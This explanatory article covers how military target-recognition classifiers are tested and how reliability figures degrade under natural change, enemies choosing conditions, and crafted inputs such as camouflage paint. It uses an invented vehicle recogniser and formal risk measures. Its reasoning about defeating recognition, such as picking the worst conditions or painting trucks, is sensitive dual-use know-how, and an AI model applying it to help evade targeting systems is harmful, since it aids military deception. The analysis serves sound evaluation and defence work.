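# Testing military classifiers against natural change, chosen conditions and crafted inputs

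## What a reliability figure for a classifier states

A military target classifier is a computer program that labels what a sensor has observed, for example as a tank, a truck, a mine or nothing of interest. Engineers call the field automatic target recognition. The programs work on images from cameras, radar and sonar, and armed forces already rely on systems that contain them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States used Maven, a targeting platform that includes AI target recognition, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

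A classifier must be tested before it goes into service, and the result is often a single percentage. It can do worse than that in the field for different reasons. The weather or terrain may differ from the test. An enemy may pick the nights and places in which the classifier does badly, or may build or paint something to fool it. How useful the percentage still is in each case depends on what it meant originally.

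### From sensor to label

A classifier takes numbers from a sensor and outputs a label. The sonar classifier in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (2026) takes a rectangular patch of an image and outputs 1 for a target (an object of interest that the users have defined in advance) or 0 for anything else. Such a classifier is a trained model, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable parameters. Developers supply examples that people have already labelled, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters until the model's labels mostly agree with the given ones, so nobody writes rules for telling a truck from a barn. Many models first compute a score, which a threshold then turns into a label.

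The trained model is usually one stage in a chain. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical design for synthetic aperture radar, which forms images by day or night and in nearly all weather. A pre-screening stage quickly scans a large scene and discards obvious background. A discrimination stage then examines the remaining regions more closely and removes natural clutter. Finally, a classification stage decides what type of object is left. A truck that pre-screening discards never reaches the classifier, so a figure for the last stage alone overstates the system's reliability. If each stage keeps 98% of the real targets that reach it, the whole chain keeps 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%.

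### Misses and false alarms

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out the four standard outcomes of testing whether a given label applies to an input. Two are correct answers and two are errors. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the program does not recognise a target that is there. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the program reports a target that is not there. The miss rate is the probability that the program does not recognise a real target.

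Overall accuracy, the fraction of all answers that are right, can hide both missed targets and false alarms when targets are rare. The guidebook gives the example of a program that always predicts that no terrorist attack is about to happen, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless. The two errors also trade off, since lowering the threshold to recognise more real tanks will generally make the program report more tanks that do not exist.

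Even familiar terms such as "probability of detection" need checking against their definitions. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) uses measures that the US Office of Naval Research defined for a competition on finding unexploded ordnance on runways. The probability of detection is the number of munitions found divided by the number present, and a find counts even if the program names the wrong type of munition. A separate figure gives the share of finds with the right type. False alarms are reported as a number per unit area of runway, not as a probability. A program can therefore have a high probability of detection under these definitions while misidentifying many of the munitions it finds and reporting many that aren't there.

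In the worked examples below, "reliability" means one minus the miss rate, so false alarms are not counted. This keeps the arithmetic short, but it is fair only if the false-alarm rate stays fixed at a level users can accept, because a program that labels everything a target never misses one.

### The parts of a reliability claim

Suppose a manufacturer says that a vehicle recogniser is "93% reliable". Reliability engineers define reliability as the ability to perform a required function under given conditions. Radios and missiles differ slightly from unit to unit, so testers draw a sample of units. Copies of a trained model are identical, so testing a hundred copies on one image gives no more information than testing one. Encounters, however, vary in the vehicle, its range and angle, the light and the background. The 93% therefore has to refer to a population of encounters, and the manufacturer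 has to state which population.

Stating the conditions behind a reliability figure requires saying how likely each situation is, as well as listing the situations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in advice to the US Department of Defense on evaluating classifiers, asks that a test set cover the important characteristics of targets, sensors and surroundings and reflect how likely each of them is. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says that performance measured on training data is valid for operations only if the data represent the defined conditions of deployment. Checking that each image is a legitimate example is fairly easy, but checking that the images together cover everything the sensor may encounter is much harder. For events that have not yet happened, simulations are the only available source of data.

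The second part of the claim is how testers sample encounters from the population. If they draw encounters at random, the observed success rate estimates the rate over the whole population, but if they use whatever footage was easy to get, it estimates the rate only for that kind of footage. Images that the developers used in training do not count as test cases, because the classifier's parameters have already been fitted to them.

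The third part is a confidence level, which allows for luck in a finite sample. Suppose a recogniser gets 93 of 100 randomly drawn encounters right. A recogniser with a true reliability of about 87% would do at least that well one time in twenty, so the strongest claim the result supports at 95% confidence is "at least 87%". With 930 right out of 1,000, that lower bound rises to about 91.5%.

This statistical confidence is separate from the confidence score that many classifiers attach to their own answers. In the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), Major General Daniel Simpson describes an experimental target recogniser that first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, and then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. On the second sensor's data it was right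 perhaps 25% of the time, but its own confidence scores, which were program outputs and not test measurements, put the figure at 90%.

Stated in full, the manufacturer's claim might read: "of vehicles met in encounters drawn at random from this population, the recogniser identifies at least 87%, at 95% confidence." This is a claim about average-case reliability, the probability of a correct result over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. It gives no information about inputs drawn in any other way. A recogniser with a 7% miss rate might miss vehicles with no pattern, or it might miss every vehicle in one particular 7% of encounters and none elsewhere. Counting successes in a random sample cannot distinguish the two, but anyone able to choose the encounters could reduce the second recogniser's success rate to zero.

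### The zero-failure test

A random-sample acceptance test uses random trials from a stated population and a pass mark fixed beforehand. The simplest version passes a system only if every trial succeeds. Schenkelberg (2015), writing for quality engineers, says this version is popular because it needs the fewest samples for a given claim.

The mathematics takes a few lines. Let the recogniser's true reliability on the population be $p$. One random encounter ends in success with probability $p$, two independent encounters both do so with probability $p^2$, and $n$ of them with probability $p^n$. If $p$ is equal to some level $R$ or lower, the probability of $n$ trials without a failure is at most $R^n$. For 95% confidence the testers choose $n$ so that a recogniser this poor would pass no more than 5% of the time:

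$$R^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R}$$

For $R = 0.90$ the right-hand side is 28.4, so the test needs 29 trials. For 0.95 it needs 59, and for 0.99 it needs 299. The number of trials is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate one wants to exclude. The documentation of `reliability`, a software library for engineers, gives 2,995 trials for 0.999, with the warning that a single failure voids the claim.

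The 95% means that at most one in twenty recognisers with a reliability of 0.90 or less will pass all 29 trials. The probability that a recogniser which has passed is better than 0.90 is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how many poor recognisers manufacturers submit.

A zero-failure rule can also reject good systems. Testers can instead allow some failures in a longer test, using the binomial formula that ReliaSoft, a vendor of reliability software, gives for one-shot systems such as missiles. To support a reliability of 0.90 at 95% confidence, they may allow one failure in 46 trials or two in 61. The National Academies' *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014) describes a similar change for the US Army's combat helmets, from a rule that allowed no penetrations in 20 shots to one that allowed 17 in 240. A helmet that a shot would penetrate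 10% of the time has about the same chance of passing either test, which for the older one is 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

Two assumptions carry the whole derivation. The first is independence: without it, multiplying $p$ by itself $n$ times is simply wrong. Three hundred video frames look like ample evidence for a claim of 0.99. If they come from ten passes over ten vehicles, and all the frames of a pass tend to succeed or fail together, the test has something closer to ten trials, and ten clean trials support a reliability of only 74% at 95% confidence. (The old helmet test put five shots into each of four helmets, which invites the same question.)

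The second assumption is that the population is the same in use as in the test. Research on target recognition routinely makes both assumptions. The sonar paper treats its data as independent samples from one unknown distribution and calls this set-up typical of its field. SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, points out in a manual on reliability for defence systems that the population beyond the sample may not exist at the time of the test, because the factory has yet to make it. Good process control makes later units resemble the sample, but a classifier's future encounters depend on weather, geography and other people's decisions, over which the manufacturer has no such control. The recogniser must also stay fixed, because retraining produces a new model for which the old trials do not count.

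### An invented vehicle recogniser

The table illustrates these points with an invented recogniser and invented figures. Each row is an operating condition, a combination of sensor, target and environment settings under which testers measure performance. The second column gives the condition mix, the share of encounters that falls in each condition.

| Operating condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Misses per 10,000 encounters |
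|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, in the open | 50% | 2% | 100 |
| Clear day, in clutter | 20% | 8% | 160 |
| Night, in the open | 15% | 6% | 90 |
| Night, in clutter | 8% | 20% | 160 |
| Fog or rain | 5% | 25% | 125 |
| Snow | 2% | 50% | 100 |
| All encounters | 100% | 7.35% | 735 |

Multiplying each share by its miss rate and adding the results gives an average miss rate of 1.00 + 1.60 + 0.90 + 1.60 + 1.25 + 1.00 = 7.35%. The average-case reliability is therefore 92.65%, or about 93%. Snow contributes as many misses as clear days in the open, though it accounts for one encounter in fifty and they account for half.

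The recogniser's reliability on this population is 0.9265, but its chance of passing the 29-trial test for 0.90 is only 0.9265²⁹, or 11%. Holding all 29 trials on clear days in the open would raise that chance to 56%, and holding them all in snow would lower it to about two in a billion. The three tests differ only in the source of the encounters.

A drop of this size in snow is plausible. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg's figures, reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Project Maven's AI managed about 60%, and only 30% in snowy conditions. Those figures describe an earlier stage of Maven and lack the population and number of trials that a full reliability claim needs, but they show how far accuracy in one condition can fall below an overall percentage.

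Random sampling is a poor way to find the rows where the recogniser performs badly. A random sample of 29 encounters from this mix is more likely than not to contain no snow. A sample of 299 would contain about six snow encounters, and if the true miss rate in snow were 50%, the recogniser could easily miss anywhere from one to five of them. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, therefore want testers to report results separately for subgroups that matter to the mission or that the data may underrepresent. For the invented recogniser, that means running enough trials in each row to fill in the table, then publishing it alongside the 93%.

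Each figure in the full table is also an average. The 2% for clear days in the open might come from errors spread evenly over all vehicles, or from one type of truck that the recogniser misses every time it is seen from one angle. Both the 93% and the row figures hold only for a particular way of selecting encounters, so it matters who or what determines which row of the table applies and which input within that row the classifier receives.

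## What separates natural change, chosen conditions and crafted inputs

When the invented recogniser misses a truck in snow, the test record contains the same entry whether the snow happened to fall, the driver waited for it, or the crew had painted the truck to fool the recogniser. The three explanations lead to different forecasts for the next hundred trucks. To tell them apart, a tester can ask three questions about how the input came about:

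1. Did anyone bring it about in order to defeat recognition?
2. Did they select an existing situation, or alter what the sensor sees?
3. Would they have chosen differently if the classifier had been a different one?

Influence on a classifier's inputs falls into four grades. Natural shift is a difference between the inputs used in testing and those met in the field that nobody caused in order to defeat recognition. An early winter or a new model of truck can produce it. An opportunistic adversary chooses when, where or in what conditions to show his vehicles but does not alter them. An improvising adversary alters what the sensor sees by guesswork, craft or trial, without a working copy of the classifier. An optimising adversary searches for inputs that defeat recognition, using the classifier itself, its answers, or a substitute model that behaves like it.

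| Grade | Meant to defeat recognition? | Selected or altered? | Depends on this classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | No | Either, for other reasons | Usually not |
| Opportunistic adversary | Yes | Selected | Sometimes |
| Improvising adversary | Yes | Altered | Loosely, through guesses and trials |
| Optimising adversary | Yes | Usually altered | Yes |

The question about purpose can be hard to answer. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines adversarial examples, the usual research term for crafted inputs, as inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. Goodfellow once photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading image model returned only the tag "material". His lecture first presents the photograph as natural but unusual data, and later counts it as an adversarial example because he had gone out of his way to find a context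 that would fool the model. A shopper could have taken the same picture innocently, so the pixels alone do not determine the grade. The outcome does not determine it either, because a failed attempt is still an adversarial example under this definition, and measuring an error rate requires counting failed attempts as well as successful ones.

The distinction between selecting and altering can also be hard to separate from the third question. *NatADiff* (2025) uses the term "natural adversarial samples" for unaltered images that a classifier gets wrong, and notes that several classifiers often fail on the same ones. An enemy with a copy of the classifier could run thousands of photographs of his own trucks through it, find the one angle from which it misses them, and use only roads that show that angle to the sensor. He alters nothing, but his choice depends entirely on the classifier, so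 he is both opportunistic and optimising. The 2% miss rate for clear days in the open would not predict how often he succeeds.

The dependence of inputs on a classifier has a formal definition. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. A "distribution map" $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of inputs that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The inputs depend on the classifier if $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ changes when $\theta$ does. Adversarial attacks are one instance, but dependence can also arise without hostile intent. For example, a navigation program that recommends the fastest road can send so many drivers there that the road becomes slow.

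Improvising differs from optimising in how much the enemy learns from each attempt. A crew that repaints its trucks and watches which ones come back learns something about the classifier, but a truck can survive because the drone ran out of battery or the operator looked elsewhere. An enemy who can submit an image and read the label learns far more from each trial. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) drew lines at random orientations across images of handwritten digits and showed them to a classifier hardened against small changes. They needed a median of six queries to find an error, with no access to the model's parameters or training data.

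### A formula for each kind of risk

Let $w_c$ be the share of encounters in operating condition $c$, and $m_c$ the recogniser's miss rate there. The average risk, 7.35% for the invented recogniser, is then

$$M_{\text{average}} = \sum_c w_c\, m_c$$

Natural shift replaces the tested condition mix $w$ with another mix $w'$:

$$M_{\text{shifted}} = \sum_c w'_c\, m_c$$

Suppose the recogniser moves to a region where half of all encounters happen in snow and the other five conditions keep their relative shares. Those five have an average miss rate of about 6.5%, so the shifted risk is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 6.5%, or about 28%. This assumes that the miss rate in each row stays the same. A new type of truck or a steeper camera angle could change those rates, and the testers would then have to measure them again.

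For an opportunistic adversary, let $A$ be the set of condition mixes he can afford, given his supply needs, his roads and the time he can spend waiting. The chosen-condition risk is the worst result in that set:

$$M_{\text{chosen}} = \max_{v \in A} \sum_c v_c\, m_c$$

If he can choose any mix, the risk is the miss rate of the worst row. Moving an encounter to a row with a higher miss rate always raises the risk, so he moves everything into snow and the risk is 50%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use this result to train and judge classifiers by their worst group. One of their tests pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Water birds mostly appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one on land. An ordinarily trained model labelled every training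 image correctly and reached 97.3% accuracy on average in testing, but only 60.0% on its worst group. When the task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

This mathematics does not require an enemy, because a maximum over mixes covers every mix in the set, whatever causes it. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the same maximum to patients grouped by which medical tests their doctors ordered, since the mix of groups may change as clinical practice changes.

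A real enemy usually has less freedom. If he cannot control the weather, 5% of encounters stay in fog or rain and 2% in snow, but he can move the other 93% to any hour and terrain. Night in clutter is the worst of the four clear-weather rows for the recogniser, so he does best by moving all 93% there, which gives 0.93 × 20% + 1.25% + 1.00%, or 20.85%.

Crafted-input risk has a different form. The enemy receives an encounter $x$ that he did not choose, and may replace it with any $x'$ in a perturbation set $S(x)$, the set of changes that the tester assumes he can make. Let $\ell(x')$ be 1 if the recogniser misses the vehicle and 0 if it does not. Then

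$$M_{\text{crafted}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(x')\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over encounters. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, give this as the natural definition for an attacker who can move each input by a limited distance. The risk is still an average, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, and not a guarantee for any single input. It is the share of encounters in which at least one permitted change would cause a miss.

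Suppose the permitted changes are all the ways of painting a truck's sides. Some scheme defeats the recogniser in 40% of encounters on clear days in the open, and in 50% on clear days in clutter. The paint makes no difference at night or in bad weather. The crafted-input risk is then 20 + 10 + 0.90 + 1.60 + 1.25 + 1.00, or 34.75%.

That figure assumes the enemy can choose a new paint scheme for every encounter, because the maximum is taken inside the average. A real truck keeps one scheme through many encounters, so the figure tends to overstate the risk. An adversary who improvises falls further short of the maximum because he follows some fixed procedure $g$, such as "paint stripes on everything". The classifier's risk against him is $\mathbb{E}_x[\ell(g(x))]$, which cannot exceed the crafted-input risk as long as his changes lie within the perturbation set. It can even fall below 7.35%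 if the stripes make trucks easier to recognise.

### Which risks can be ranked

The chosen-condition risk is at least as high as the average risk whenever the enemy can produce the tested mix of conditions, because he could leave that mix unchanged. If he can't, the chosen-condition risk can be lower. For example, an enemy who operates only in open desert under clear skies can choose between day, when the miss rate is 2%, and night, when it is 6%. Even at night, the miss rate is lower than the 7.35% that the test predicts. Natural change can also raise the miss rate more than hostile choice does. The miss rate was 28% in the snowy region, against 20.85% for the enemy who could choose hour and terrain but not the weather.

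Crafted-input risk is also at least as high as the average if the enemy may leave an input unchanged. It can be higher or lower than chosen-condition risk, because an enemy who crafts inputs edits a scene he is given instead of picking one. In the example, painting trucks (34.75%) does more damage than choosing hour and terrain (20.85%), but less than waiting as long as necessary for snow (50%).

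An enemy with both powers is at least as damaging as one with either, provided that he may decline to use them. He can copy the painter by keeping the tested mix, and copy the chooser by leaving his trucks unpainted. Let $m_c^S$ be the crafted-input miss rate within condition $c$. His risk is

$$M_{\text{both}} = \max_{v \in A} \sum_c v_c\, m_c^S$$

If he can paint trucks and choose hour and terrain but not weather, he moves the 93% to clear days in clutter, where paint works best. The risk is then 0.93 × 50% + 2.25%, or 48.75%. Without paint, he would choose night. A test that finds the worst condition for ordinary trucks and then tries paint only in that condition would miss his best option.

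The grades therefore form a partial order, meaning that only some pairs can be ranked by severity. Passing a test against painted trucks does not show that a recogniser would pass one against trucks that move at night.

Two results bear on the missing ranking but do not supply it. Pydi and Jog compare an attacker who moves individual inputs with one who replaces the whole distribution of inputs, and prove that the second is at least as damaging when both have the same budget. They measure the second attacker's budget by Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If the budget limits the farthest that any probability moves, the two attackers do equal damage. If it limits an average distance, the second attacker has more options, because he can move a few inputs a long way and leave the rest alone. The proof needs a common scale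 for both budgets, and there is no obvious scale for comparing an afternoon spent painting with a week spent waiting for snow.

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) bounds the risk under a shifted distribution by a crafted-input risk plus a term for the size of the shift:

$$M_{\text{shifted}} \le M_{\text{crafted}}(R) + \frac{\mu}{R}$$

Here $R$ is the distance by which the attacker may move each input, and $\mu$ is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. If inputs move by $\mu$ on average, at most a fraction $\mu/R$ of them can move farther than $R$, and the crafted-input risk already covers the rest. The shift adds at most ten percentage points to that risk when $\mu$ is a tenth of $R$, but the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative when $\mu$ is as large as $R$. Snowfall changes most of the pixels in an image, so a tester could learn very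 little about snow by applying this formula to a test against small pixel changes.

The line between choosing a scene and editing one also depends on which changes the tester includes in the perturbation set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies adversaries who can use a model to change the weather or lighting in an existing image. If the set includes every operating condition, an enemy who edits images is stronger than one who chooses conditions. Suppose the recogniser misses half of the trucks only in fog and the other half only at night. An enemy who must choose one condition for all the trucks hides half of them, but one who can choose a condition for each truck hides them all. No real enemy can set the weather for each truck, though he may be able to do something similar by choosing when each one departs.

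### What an attacker may do

A perturbation set is one way to specify an enemy's options. Gilmer and colleagues proposed a broader classification because they thought research on defences had settled on rules with little connection to security. Under those rules, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. The broader classification has five "action spaces", which differ in whether the attacker chooses the starting point and in the constraints on the finished input.

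| Action space | Starting point | Constraint on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Handed to the attacker | No human can detect the change | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Handed to the attacker | The content stays the same | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | A human would take it for a real input | Voice command hidden in harmless-sounding audio |
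| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a required content or still works | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Face shown to a stolen phone |

The table leaves out natural shift because it involves no attacker. An opportunistic adversary comes closest to content-constrained input, since he may show the sensor any scene he can arrange, provided it contains a working truck on its way somewhere useful. He has that wider choice if he can send any vehicle by any route, but if he must disguise a particular truck on a particular road, he is making a content-preserving perturbation. Optimising adversaries can appear in all five rows, because the table describes what an attacker may present, not how he finds it. Gilmer and colleagues treat the attacker's knowledge of the model separately, with levels ranging from full access to its parameters to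 a limited number of queries.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier will get a random input wrong. This succeeds against the invented recogniser in 7.35% of encounters. An attacker who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can present it repeatedly, as a truck driver could repeat the one journey that worked. Goodfellow gives this as the reason that security tests cannot assume independent trials.

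The military case fits the classification imperfectly in several ways. An enemy who wants to cause misses is never unconstrained, because a miss requires a real target. Decoys do fit the unconstrained row, but they cause false alarms, which the miss rate does not count. To cause a miss, the enemy has to preserve the target's function more than its appearance. A tank must still move and fire, just as malware can look like anything as long as it runs. The enemy also chooses only part of the starting point, since he picks the road and the hour but not the sensor's altitude or the clouds.

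The non-suspicious row raises a different difficulty because it assumes that someone sees the input and that their suspicion matters. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about a face-recognition gate, where attackers have to look natural only if guards are watching. A brightly patterned truck may defeat a drone that picks targets on its own but gain nothing against one whose operator looks at the picture first. The correct row for the enemy therefore depends on the defender's procedures and can change when they do.

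### Cases in which the purpose is unclear

Some cases are easy to classify, such as the black and white zebra stripes that photographs showed on Russian trucks in Ukraine in June 2026. Experts quoted in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* thought the stripes were aimed at the AI in Ukrainian drones. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* notes that such conspicuous paint could make the trucks easier for human operators to spot. A crew that accepts this risk presumably expects the paint to help in some other way, most likely by fooling a machine. The stripes therefore count as the work of an improvising adversary, whether or not they succeed.

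A night attack is harder to categorise. A U.S. Marine Corps training text says forces may attack in poor visibility to exploit better night-vision equipment, continue an attack that began in daylight, gain surprise or make up for inferior strength, and that darkness can conceal the movement of large forces. A study by the U.S. Army Center of Military History treats night, fog and snowstorms as settings for combat in two world wars, long before any classifier could have motivated the choice. If "recognition" includes recognition by people, as it does in these definitions, an attack under cover of darkness is the work of an opportunistic adversary, while one that merely continues past sunset is natural shift. Captured orders could show which it was, as could timing, if the share of movement at night rose soon after the recogniser entered service and not before.

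If all encounters took place at night, in the tested proportion of 15 in the open to 8 in clutter, the miss rate would be 10.9%, whatever the commander intended.

Smoke laid to hide from human gunners counts as improvised, even if the crew had never heard of an automatic recogniser, because they altered what a sensor would see in order to avoid recognition. Gilmer and colleagues observe that smoke, camouflage and disguises deceive people too, and that fooling a classifier on purpose is a problem older than machine learning. A change of habit would distinguish smoke aimed at the machine. Crews who keep using the same smoke in the same places are not responding to the recogniser, but they probably are if they begin to lay it where drones patrol and no gunners are present.

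Armour cages look like disguise but are mostly protection. The South China Morning Post's *‘Turtle tanks’* describes the metal structures that both sides in Ukraine welded onto vehicles as a last-ditch defence against artillery, anti-tank missiles and small drones carrying explosives. These structures also change the vehicle's outline. The War Zone's *New Russian turtle tank with cage like armor emerges on Ukrainian battlefield* describes a tank whose added layer makes its smooth shell look more like a porcupine, and Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* mentions flexible metal rods arranged like branches and sheds of corrugated sheet metal. A recogniser trained on bare tanks might well miss all of these. Yet an analyst quoted by Business Insider called the caged tank a "giant target" that an observer would still identify as a tank. The cage is designed to keep explosives away from the hull,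 and one designed for concealment would have been smaller. On this evidence the cage is natural shift, even though an enemy built it deliberately in wartime. It would become improvisation if crews began to add sheets that stop no blast and only break up the outline.

Fog can also make it unclear which part of the system failed. Thick fog can hide every trace of a vehicle from a camera, and then no classifier could do better than guess from the image. Pydi and Jog separate the error of a given classifier from the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the same inputs. A better-trained classifier might find a truck in light fog, but in dense fog only another sensor can. To find out how much of the 25% miss rate in fog or rain is due to the classifier, testers can show the recorded images to trained analysts or compare them with radar data from the same moment. If the analysts find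 a truck that the classifier missed, the classifier is at fault. If nobody can find it in the image, the miss still counts against the system, but retraining the classifier won't help. An enemy who waits for such fog is opportunistic, but he is exploiting a weakness in the camera rather than in the classifier.

### Why dependence can matter more than intent

Testers rarely have captured orders, and often don't need them. Gilmer and colleagues argue that any procedure that does not depend on the defender's model amounts to a distribution over inputs, however hostile its author. The defender can collect samples from that distribution. If zebra stripes stay the same, testers can photograph striped trucks, draw encounters with them at random and run the same zero-failure test they use for ordinary trucks. Developers can also train on the photographs, and Goodfellow says that a defender who can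 respond to a fixed attack usually wins.

Once the procedure that produces the inputs depends on the model, testers have no fixed distribution to sample. A good score for version two of the recogniser on the inputs that defeated version one shows that the developers repaired known failures, but an enemy who repeats his search against version two will find different ones. In the notation of Kehrenberg and colleagues, the testers have measured the new model on $\mathcal{D}(\theta_1)$, but the enemy's new inputs will come from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_2)$.

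This can happen without any wish to deceive. Suppose the recogniser works best on one highway, and supply drivers leave that highway because so many trucks burn there. They are trying to stay alive, and most of them know nothing about image recognition. Their detour still moves encounters out of the conditions in which the recogniser does well, and a better model would push them onto different roads again. A tester who treated this as natural shift and relied on last year's mix of conditions would overestimate the recogniser's performance, and would also overestimate it if the drivers had studied the software.

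Dependence on the classifier may also leave traces that intent alone does not. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical detector for batches of small photographs. The researchers tested it on images that an optimisation method had altered to fool a classifier, and on a harmless change, a newer collection of the same kinds of picture. The detector caught all the altered batches while raising false alarms on fewer than 10% of the harmless ones, and it still caught almost all of them with false alarms held to 1%. This result is encouraging for detecting inputs altered pixel by pixel, under one mild kind of natural change, but it provides little evidence about detecting a truck whose driver waits for dusk, because the image of that truck is ordinary.

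Intent still helps to forecast when an input will change. The enemy will redesign a cage when the explosives it is meant to stop change, and will alter paint meant to fool a classifier when the classifier changes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that developers would need thousands of images of the painted vehicles to retrain a model, after which the enemy could change the pattern and the cycle would begin again. A test result is useful only for as long as that cycle lasts. If the enemy needs a month to devise and spread a new pattern, a random-sample test on the current pattern supports a claim for perhaps a month. An enemy who obtains a working copy of the classifier can start searching for the next pattern that day.

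## Change that nobody aims at the classifier

Natural shift can change the mix of conditions, how things look within a condition, the proportions of targets, or the types of target that exist. A table of miss rates by operating condition remains useful under some of these changes but not others.

In the simplest case, only the mix of conditions changes, as in the region where half of all encounters happened in snow. The miss rate in each row stays the same, so testers only have to recalculate the average.

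Appearance can also change within a condition. The invented recogniser's table has a single row for clear days in the open, whatever the colour of the soil or the height of the drone. If the unit moves from green fields to red desert, half of its encounters may still fall in that row, but the 2% miss rate may no longer hold. Recalculation cannot fix this, because nobody has measured the new rate.

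Real targets may become rarer among the objects that the sensor observes. This does not change the miss rate, which counts only real targets, but it makes each alarm less likely to be real. Suppose the recogniser finds 92.65% of vehicles and raises a false alarm for 1% of other objects. If vehicles make up 10% of all objects, 91% of its alarms are real, but if they make up 1%, only 48% of its alarms are real. The mix of vehicle types may also change. Suppose that on clear days in the open the recogniser misses 11% of flatbed trucks and 1% of other vehicles. The miss rate for that row is 2%, as in the table, when flatbeds make up a tenth of the vehicles, but 6% when they make up half. Testers can calculate the new rate only if they recorded results for flatbeds separately.

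A vehicle type that was in neither the training data nor the test may also appear. The table has no row for it, and its miss rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The same event can be a change of mix or a change of appearance, depending on how finely testers have divided the table. A steeper camera angle is a change of mix if each angle has its own rows, and otherwise it is a change of appearance inside every row. But finer division requires more trials. Six conditions, five angles and ten vehicle types make 300 rows, and running even the 29-trial test in each would take 8,700 trials.

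### The same recogniser in winter

Suppose the invented recogniser stays in service through a winter with more darkness, fog and snow than the test population had.

| Operating condition | Miss rate | Tested share | Winter share | Misses per 10,000 winter encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, in the open | 2% | 50% | 25% | 50 |
| Clear day, in clutter | 8% | 20% | 15% | 120 |
| Night, in the open | 6% | 15% | 20% | 120 |
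| Night, in clutter | 20% | 8% | 15% | 300 |
| Fog or rain | 25% | 5% | 10% | 250 |
| Snow | 50% | 2% | 15% | 750 |
| All encounters | | 100% | 100% | 1,590 |

The average miss rate rises from 7.35% to 15.9%, although neither the model nor the miss rate in any row has changed. The manufacturer's "93% reliable" figure falls to about 84%, and snow now accounts for nearly half of all misses.

This reweighting is valid if the model and its threshold are unchanged, testers sampled every condition that occurs in the new mix, and the encounters within each row resemble those in the test, including the proportions of vehicle types and viewing angles. Testers also need to know each condition's share of winter encounters. Weather records and flight logs help and require no image labeling, but they measure hours rather than encounters. If drivers stay put when it snows, a month with snow 15% of the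 time may have far fewer than 15% of its encounters in snow.

If the testers had never sampled snow, the other five rows would contribute 8.4 percentage points to the winter average, and snow would contribute anything from 0 to 15 points. The testers could then say only that the average was between 8.4% and 23.4%. Dropping the snow row and rescaling the other weights to add up to 100% would give 9.9%. That assumes the recogniser does as well in snow as it does on average in the other conditions, which is badly wrong for this recogniser.

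### How far miss rates move when conditions change

Reweighting works only while the rate in each row stays the same, and research on radar target recognition gives some idea of how easily it changes. Researchers report accuracy under a "standard operating condition", in which training and test images were taken in similar circumstances, and under "extended operating conditions", in which something such as the viewing angle differs. For decades they have mostly used MSTAR, which two US defence research agencies released in the 1990s and which contains synthetic aperture radar images of ten military vehicles.

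The main variable in MSTAR is the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar looks down at the target. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual protocol. The classifier trains on 2,747 images taken at 17°, and the standard test uses 2,425 images taken at 15°. Both sets show the same ten individual vehicles, down to the serial number. The extended tests use images taken at 30° or 45°, but only of three or four vehicle types. Having fewer types makes these tests easier in one respect, because a random guess is right a third of the time with three types and a tenth of the time with ten. Another extended test keeps the angle similar but uses different individual vehicles for two of the types.

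The difference between 17° and 15° is physically small. On flat ground, a vehicle three metres tall casts a radar shadow 9.8 metres long at 17° and 11.2 metres at 15°, but only 5.2 metres at 30° and 3.0 metres at 45°. The vehicle's reflections also change with the angle, and Zhou and colleagues note that even a fairly small change may alter which parts reflect most strongly.

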